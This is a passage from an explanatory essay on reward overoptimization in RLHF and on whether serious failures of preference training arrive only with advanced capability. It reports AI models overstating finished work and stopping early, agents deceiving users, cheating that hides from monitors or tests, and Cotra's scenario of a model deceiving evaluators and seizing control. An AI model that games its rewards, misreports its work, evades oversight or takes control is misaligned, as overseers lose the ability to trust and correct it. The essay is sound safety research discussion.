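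These results describe an agent that maximizes a fixed objective with full knowledge of its environment. Current language models do not closely match this description. Developers usually stop training early and freeze the weights, and the paper acknowledges that the deployed systems do not explicitly optimize the objective. It recommends studying when such frozen systems are safe and whether continually updating the objective could prevent catastrophe.

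### A scale for catastrophic performance

Later in 2026, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy revised their definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They report that an early version of their March paper had based it on the value achieved by an extremely competent agent with an unrelated goal. They now call this problematic because the definition then depends on what such an agent would probably do, which is far from obvious.

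The new definition again has two reference values. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to the designer's preferences. To make this precise, they take the probability distribution over histories that the shortest computer program can describe, and require the history to be independent of those preferences. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

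V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In the paper's small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a value of 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic (η = 0.5), because it would have removed half the value people would otherwise have enjoyed. A robot that breaks a vase also performs below the baseline, but its η is close to zero.

The paper uses the building game Minecraft to argue that a full drop to the orthogonal value would be a catastrophe. A player has spent a long time building a city, and an AI agent joins to help. The shortest programs describe worlds such as a random jumble of blocks or a grid filled with air. No program that short could describe a city, so the orthogonal value corresponds to losing everything the player built. That outcome is still far better than the worst case, a city deliberately made of things the player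 detests. This fits the usual worry that misaligned AI would cause harm as a side effect rather than out of malice.

The definition measures harm but not its likelihood. Under the March theorem's independence assumption, the change makes little difference because every outcome has the same expected value before the designer provides any information. An unrelated goal then leads to the same average result as an unrelated course of events.

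### Onset, concealment and scale of harm

A policy needs very little capability for the failure to begin. Gans's three-response example requires only an error in the score, a policy that sometimes produces the overrated response, and enough selection. Greater capability can give a policy new exploits, as it did in the traffic tasks, so some failures begin only once a policy is skilled enough. Even then, the policy need not understand the people or programs that do the scoring.

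A failure can also escape notice without anybody hiding it. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%, even though a traffic policy cannot conceal anything. The misleading programs in Wen and colleagues' study may also have arisen through ordinary selection.

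Written reasoning can become misleading in a similar way. Golechha and colleagues found that when they added a KL penalty to training, an Olmo model still learned to cheat, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty favors text that resembles the model's earlier writing, which may be enough to explain the result.

METR warns that developers who penalize the cheating they detect could teach models to cheat in subtler ways. If a monitor catches every obvious exploit but misses the subtle ones, training with a penalty removes the obvious exploits and continues to reward the subtle ones. The model does not need to intend this, but it must be capable of subtle exploits.

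Unlike overoptimization, deliberate concealment requires strategic capability, because a model that hides its conduct from an observer must have some idea of what the observer can see. Agents already do this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both overstepped its task and used some form of deception. METR selected the cases for being deliberate, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such behavior is. Strategic capability also does not always lead to concealment, since o3 usually described its exploits openly.

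The scale of harm depends most on capability. An agent with a badly specified goal cannot do much damage if it can barely edit a program, but it might if it can operate an energy grid. Scale also depends on how much access developers give the agent and how many people use it. Even a modest flaw can spread widely in a popular product, as GPT-4o's flattery did.

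## Whether failures of preference training must wait for advanced capabilities

Some AI safety researchers expect preference training to fail only once AI systems become far more capable. Most of them mean only certain kinds of failure. The claim would be false if it covered every kind, because overoptimization has already occurred in small game-playing networks and GPT-3 models.

### What holders of the timing claim expect

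In *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disagree about whether the good behavior of models like GPT-4 is evidence that later systems will be safe. Kokotajlo thought those models mainly lacked "agency skills", the ability to pursue ambitious goals unaided, in varied environments and over long periods. He feared that problems with corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, would be mild at first and become "severe precisely when AIs start getting really agentic". When Barnett asked how sharp the change would be, Kokotajlo had no ready answer.

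In a similar forum discussion, one commenter expected RLHF to break down for "highly situationally aware, highly agentic opaque systems". The commenter did not expect such systems to take requests too literally, because they would fully understand what people meant.

Kokotajlo cites an earlier version of the idea from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A weak system might behave well because it is biding its time. It might also sincerely try to help until it is intelligent enough to reach a conclusion that turns it against people. Kokotajlo finds the second explanation plausible. If it were true, there would be nothing for a test of the weaker system to detect.

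*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) gives the most detailed account of how the failure might happen. A company trains one very powerful model, Alex, using human feedback on many difficult tasks. Alex becomes a good planner and learns how its training works and what its evaluators are like. The evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Alex learns to "play the training game", always appearing safe and deceiving people when that earns more reward. The damage is limited while the company keeps control. Once many copies of Alex are doing research in the outside world, taking control of its own rewards may become Alex's best strategy.

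Cotra considers a takeover more likely than not if three assumptions hold: companies race ahead, this kind of training scales far enough, and developers take only basic precautions against one. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to simplify the discussion, not because she believed them. She expects the same training to be good enough to handle "day-to-day" problems, such as prejudiced speech or an AI system deleting a codebase.

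In a 2023 defense of early RLHF research, Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 Atari experiments, responded to critics who thought the whole approach could never work. He wrote that "almost all of the arguments kick in after human level" and that nobody knew how far after. The two difficulties he had in mind were that people may be unable to judge the consequences of what a very capable system proposes, and that a system may behave well until it can act too quickly for anyone to stop it. He thought it very unclear whether these would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society.

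Kokotajlo uses "failure" to mean a system that resists correction, Cotra to mean a takeover, and Christiano to mean that human evaluation no longer keeps a system safe. None of them denies that preference training produces flawed chatbots long before any of these happens. But readers can easily take their statements as the broader claim that nothing important goes wrong with preference training until systems are highly capable.

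### The argument from overoptimization

The case against the broader claim has three steps:

1. Overoptimization is a failure of preference training.
2. Overoptimization occurs in systems that lack strategic capability.
3. Therefore, at least one failure of preference training does not have to wait for strategic capability.

Whether overoptimization counts as a failure of preference training depends partly on the method. Best-of-n gives the cleanest evidence that overoptimization requires no strategy from the policy, but it doesn't train the policy, so only the reward model has learned from preferences. Someone could accept every best-of-n curve and still maintain that training a policy on preferences fails only once models have advanced capabilities. The summaries that got worse under reinforcement learning in the study by Stiennon and colleagues are harder to dismiss, because training itself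 made the policy worse, as judged by people.

A developer who stops near the peak also ends up with a better model than before. Preference training has then worked, although the assumption that a higher score always means a better model has failed. The premise is therefore true of training that goes past the peak, and of policies that learn, at any point in training, to exploit their evaluators' mistakes.

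There is stronger evidence that strategic capability is unnecessary. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* recounts Christiano's story about an OpenAI model whose reward measured how positive its text sounded. During training, the model converged on wedding parties as the most positive subject, and it then turned any prompt into a description of one. A model could do this without any representation of its training process. However, the reward measured sentiment rather than people's preferences, so the story illustrates the mechanism but is not a case of preference training. The Atari policies are a closer example, because they learned from comparisons and had no way to represent a judge.

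However, "advanced capabilities" can mean much more than strategic capability. The traffic policies needed considerable skill to carry out their exploits, and a policy has to write well before it can produce a persuasive false argument. The argument here counts against the claim that failure must wait for situational awareness, long-term planning or superhuman intelligence, but not against the claim that some failures require skill.

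If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, but one counterexample refutes only the claim that all failures of preference training must wait for advanced capabilities. It doesn't show that early failures are common or that late ones are less likely.

### Where RLHF can go wrong

Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, divides failures of RLHF into three kinds. Human labelers may reward the wrong thing, the reward model may fail to predict what labelers would say, or reinforcement learning may produce a policy that is dangerously capable and pursues something other than its reward. The division makes it easier to see which failures depend on capability:

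| What goes wrong | Early example | Capability the policy needs | What more capability could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers reward the wrong thing | The claw that seemed to grasp a ball | Enough skill to produce something that looks right | Deliberate deception, and work too complex for people to judge |
| The reward model mispredicts labelers | Badly written summaries with high scores | Only the ability to produce an overrated output | New and rarer kinds of overrated output |
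| A capable policy pursues something else | None among the overoptimization experiments | Enough to plan and cause serious harm | Hiding its aims until it can act on them |

Overoptimization provides direct evidence about failures of labelers and reward models, but very little about policies with aims of their own, which Kokotajlo and others with similar views worry about most. Gleave found failures of the labelers, the reward model and the policy all plausible, and saw no particular reason to worry less about the reward model than about the other two.

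He also described how a reward model might fail late even though the policy never becomes strategic. Suppose a pretrained model is harmless, and light training on human feedback brings out skills it already has. Developers then want it to do a task better than any human whose work it learned from. Light training can't achieve that, so they need many more steps of reinforcement learning. Fresh human labels for all those steps would cost too much, so they rely on the reward model, and the policy ends up exploiting it. The failure comes late because that is when developers demand more from the policy and apply more optimization pressure to get it.

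If this scenario is realistic, the success of lightly trained chatbots is a poor guide to what happens when developers train models beyond human performance. Overoptimization would then also be a problem in the future that the timing claim describes.

Another researcher in the same discussion was less worried, and argued that the reward model only has to guide the policy, which is the end product, to good behavior. It doesn't have to withstand unlimited optimization, and each batch of human labels makes a little more optimization safe. Gleave largely agreed, and suggested that developers could go further by training a policy against the current reward model, collecting human feedback on the result, then returning the policy to its earlier state and retraining it with a corrected reward model. They would move on only once people approved of the behavior.

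With this procedure, developers would keep a policy that had never earned reward for an exploit people could recognize. Gleave expected it to need many more labels than ordinary RLHF, and proposed using the difference to measure the burden of a weak reward model. Restarting from the original policy also worked best in the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, though some overoptimization remained.

### Poor measurement or misalignment

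One objection is that overoptimization is only a measurement problem, because the reward model measures preferences poorly and a policy without goals can't be misaligned.

With best-of-n, overoptimization does seem to be a failure of measurement alone, because the policy is exactly as good as before once a developer switches off the reward model. But reinforcement learning puts the mistake into the policy's weights. A policy that has learned to flatter will keep flattering when nobody is scoring it, and on prompts it never saw in training, as GPT-4o did with users all over the world. A developer can therefore test whether a failure is one of measurement alone by removing the reward model and seeing whether the behavior remains.

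The rest of the disagreement is mostly about words. Gleave and the other researcher defined reward hacking differently. Gleave used the term for errors in the reward model, because the policy is trained on that model's score. The other researcher used it only for cases where people reward the wrong thing, and described a faulty reward model as one that learns too little from its data. Overoptimized policies are probably not "misaligned" if the word means having a hidden goal, but some clearly are if it means reliably doing something other than what the developers wanted.

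### Whether developers can see the failure and stop it

A more practical objection is that overoptimization is easy to handle, because developers can watch for the decline, stop training early or retrain the reward model.

This often works in the experiments because a gold score shows where the peak is. In a product, somebody has to notice the decline without a gold score, and OpenAI's tests did not detect it in GPT-4o. Retraining also does not correct the evaluators' own mistakes.

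*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how hard the decline in quality can be to see. It draws mostly on one researcher's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were difficult to check, the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. To the researcher, such models seemed to be improving faster at making work look good than at making it good.

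Having another copy of the model review the work helped, but some write-ups still convinced reviewers that unfinished tasks were complete. Runs in which the model cheated and overstated its results achieved less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be only weakly related to real progress. A developer who used those ratings to decide when to stop training might miss the point at which real performance peaked.

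These observations come from unusually demanding use, without a controlled comparison, and Opus 4.6 was noticeably better than Opus 4.5. The post suggests that the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, but doesn't test this. Still, the objection depends on a good independent measure of quality. Developers have one for mathematics problems with known answers, but often lack one for research plans, strategy or long reports, so early stopping is less reliable for those tasks.

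### Quality and safety

In most documented cases, padded answers and flattery make a chatbot worse without making it dangerous. A summary twice as long as it should be, for example, harms nobody.

The distinction is less clear when people rely on the output for safety. If a model reviews the safety of another AI system and leaves out the problems that were hardest to investigate, the poor quality of the review becomes a safety problem. Redwood Research similarly argues that a model that does sloppy work wherever checking is hard will slow down safety research more than capabilities research. Safety research contains many open-ended questions whose answers can't be checked quickly, whereas progress in capabilities is often easier to measure. Redwood estimates that the difference is still modest.

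This also affects the most hopeful version of the timing claim, in which preference training works up to human level and fails only later, so developers might use trustworthy human-level systems to help align the next generation. Christiano was interested in approaches of this kind. But people would have to give those systems the kind of work that is hardest to check. A model with no hostile aims could still be a bad choice for the job, because it learned in training to produce research that looks convincing.

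To judge how much overoptimization matters for safety, researchers could measure how often AI work that reviewers have approved later turns out to be wrong, particularly where a safety decision depended on it. This would be more informative than counting complaints about chatbots, which will not settle the question.

### A different and more dangerous failure

People who think failures of preference training must wait for advanced capabilities can also accept that overoptimization happens early and say that they fear a different failure. I think they are mostly right about this.

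 A policy that behaves well in training because it has aims of its own might never exploit its reward model at all.

Overoptimization in weak systems is only slight evidence that preference training will fail catastrophically in very capable ones. To use invented numbers, suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance of such a catastrophe. They might put the probability of seeing overoptimization in weak systems at 95% if the catastrophe is coming and 90% if it isn't. Observing it should then raise their estimate from 50% to about 51%.

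The two failures may still share a cause. In Cotra's scenario, Alex learns to deceive people because their mistakes lead them to reward deception, and the simulated claw learned to hover in front of a ball because of the same mistakes. Unlike the claw, Alex can look for such mistakes deliberately. A Redwood Research post describes a similar route from current behavior to a takeover. A model that has learned to seek apparent success might come to pursue it more broadly and over longer periods, and eventually tamper with whatever people use to check on it. The post attributes current models' behavior to a jumble of habits that did well in training, combined with motivated reasoning, rather than to such a goal.

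Researchers can test whether the connection is real by training increasingly capable models on rewards with known flaws and checking whether the models learn separate tricks or a general aim. The mixed results on wider misbehavior after learned cheating came from tasks graded by programs, so a test that used a reward model trained on human preferences would give more direct evidence.

### How the views have changed

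Good behavior in current models is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Barnett argued that models like GPT-4 already follow human values in practice and that people who had expected this to be difficult should be more optimistic. Kokotajlo replied that he had always expected good behavior from systems too weak to seize power. Vladimir Nesov thought the properties of existing models "don't work as evidence about this either way", because those models could not yet carry out long-term plans.

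Kokotajlo did change his mind about some things. After Barnett quoted a passage from Bostrom, he accepted that Bostrom had apparently expected understanding and agency to develop together, so models that understood people well before they became good agents were a welcome surprise. Over about five years, he had also grown more hopeful about making AI systems corrigible, though he attributed less than half of that change to language models.

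Christiano acknowledged in 2023 that he had expected reinforcement learning over long tasks to play a larger part by then. He still thought it might become important later and bring back many of the same risks. Developers have since used much more of it, so the good behavior of lightly trained models in 2023 is weaker evidence about current models than it seemed at the time.

In a more recent forum discussion, participants revisited predictions made in 2022, about three years earlier. One was puzzled that colleagues had become so much more optimistic, since in this participant's view anyone could have predicted that RLHF would appear to work for a long time. Another answered that, in situations far from its training, Claude 3 Opus had acted as if it cared about people, and that most known reward hacks were simple habits such as agreeing too readily or using bulleted lists. This second participant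 judged the evidence to be worth about one bit, which doubles the odds that training generalizes well. That would raise a probability of 50% to 67%, or one of 10% to 18%.

The puzzled participant then conceded that the evidence counted more against some of the 2022 views. Others were unconvinced and pointed to GPT-4o and Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They added that success with Claude 3 Opus does not address training over long tasks or work that people cannot supervise.

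Redwood Research's post estimates about a 70% chance that the overselling and early stopping it describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will be almost eliminated, on tasks that are similarly demanding for the models of the time. It predicts that similar misalignment will very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the answer. If these predictions are right, the failures that remain will mostly be ones that are hard to check.

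Kokotajlo's condition has now been partly met. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came much closer to what he meant by agency than GPT-4 did. The attack fits his expectation that problems become severe as agency grows, but it does not show that preference training was the cause, because programs also grade much of such agents' training.

### Early failures as warning and practice

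If some failures come early, researchers can study them while the stakes are low. This was much of Christiano's case for working on RLHF. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw of a method nobody has built, or to test a remedy without a system that has the problem. Overoptimization has helped with both difficulties, because researchers can produce it with few resources, measure it and compare ways of reducing it.

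Some people would even welcome an obvious breakdown of RLHF before systems become dangerous, because it would force developers to adopt methods that keep working at higher levels of capability. They are assuming that the early failure would resemble the later one. Developers have time to react when a gold score falls gradually, but a system that is waiting for an opportunity might not give any such warning.

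Christiano described an experiment that would reveal the difference. In it, an overseer corrects a model whenever it tries to cheat, but a sufficiently capable model could disable the overseer. If weaker models behaved well and a stronger one then disabled the overseer with no earlier failed attempts, people would have seen a sudden transition in the laboratory. He expected such evidence to persuade leading companies to slow down, though perhaps only by a year or two. His debate opponent, Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, doubted that bad behavior in a laboratory would persuade anyone.

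Punishing a warning sign could also hide the danger without removing it. Cotra considers what happens if Alex tries to seize control and fails. The obvious response is to give the attempt a large negative reward, but this might teach Alex to be more patient, so researchers would see fewer signs of trouble.

In a talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra argues that safety measurements become harder to interpret once models know a lot about their own situation, though she admits that situational awareness is still a vague concept. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of tasks when it thinks nobody is checking and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it will cheat on only 3% of them. Developers would measure a tenfold improvement over a model that recognized no tests, but users would still face the same 30% rate. An Atari policy could not have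 produced this false improvement, which is one reason that experience with overoptimization only partly prepares developers for more capable systems.

### The risk of false confidence

Fixing early failures could also make developers too confident, as Cotra worried in 2022. Companies have to solve everyday problems before they can sell a model, and human feedback may solve them well enough without reducing the risk of a takeover. A company that sincerely cares about safety could see its measurements improve and keep training more powerful systems with few precautions against takeover. In *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF*, a forum summary of their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues warned more broadly that relying on RLHF without additional safety techniques "risks doubling down on flawed approaches".

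Christiano did not think this was a good reason to avoid RLHF. If RLHF can fix a problem, developers will eventually use it, and until then they can hide the problem in cruder ways. He thought it was unrealistic to expect superficial failures to push companies toward deeper solutions. Researchers can also still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak supervision, to study the problems it would otherwise hide.

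That answers the proposal to leave early failures unfixed, but the confidence can still be misplaced. Redwood Research's post reports that Anthropic's published descriptions of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 suggested very well-aligned models, which did not match the researcher's experience of using them. The post attributes the mismatch partly to unusual usage and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own measurements, which would be a case of Goodhart's law.

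The post also describes how choosing between training methods could make the problem worse. A company that compares several methods will keep the one whose models behave best with users. Models that have stopped cheating would pass this comparison, but so would models that still cheat in training and no longer do so where users can see it. A model scheming to gain power would be in the second group. The company would be applying best-of-n to its training methods, with visible good behavior as the proxy.

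So a remedy deserves more confidence if it also reduces failures on tests that developers didn't use to create it. A lower failure rate on the test that first revealed the problem is weaker evidence, because developers have usually been optimizing against that test since.

### Research that is useful whatever the timing

People who disagree about timing can still agree on some research. Better ways to judge difficult work are probably the clearest example. They would reduce the reward for convincing but wrong programs and reports now and, later, for the kind of deception that Cotra describes. Christiano wanted more work on training AI systems to give correct answers when human overseers cannot easily judge them. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person decide. Another is recursive reward modeling, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate other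 AI systems' output. Both build directly on RLHF.

Christiano was also enthusiastic about preventing failures that are rare compared with the amount of training data. If a dangerous response appears once in a million prompts, a set of 100,000 comparisons has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. More ordinary training on such data will hardly reduce the problem, even if it improves average quality. One way to find more examples is adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains on them. It helps against accidental errors, and also against deliberate ones if the search can find them.

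Gleave was more pessimistic about making reward models withstand every attack, calling this largely intractable. He preferred designs that do not need a robust reward model, such as those in which people keep correcting the policy during training. Effort spent on one approach is unavailable for the other, but researchers can pursue either without knowing when more dangerous failures will begin.

A third kind of work concerns models that apparently have information they leave out of their reports. When the researcher at Redwood Research asked Opus 4.5 whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. Experiments on such cases are easy to run because the answer is easy to check. They might show whether a model has the relevant information when it writes a misleading report, and so help distinguish a learned habit from a knowing choice.

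The value of other work depends more on timing. Correcting a reward model's preference for length or emojis improves current products, and companies have commercial reasons to do it without help from safety researchers. Redwood Research expects those incentives to be enough for failures that customers easily notice, but is more doubtful about the others. People who expect the worst failures to come from capable systems with their own aims should give more weight to detecting concealed aims and testing whether good behavior survives when a model believes nobody is watching. People mainly worried about what AI systems are already doing should give more weight to tasks where nobody can reliably tell good work from work that only looks good.
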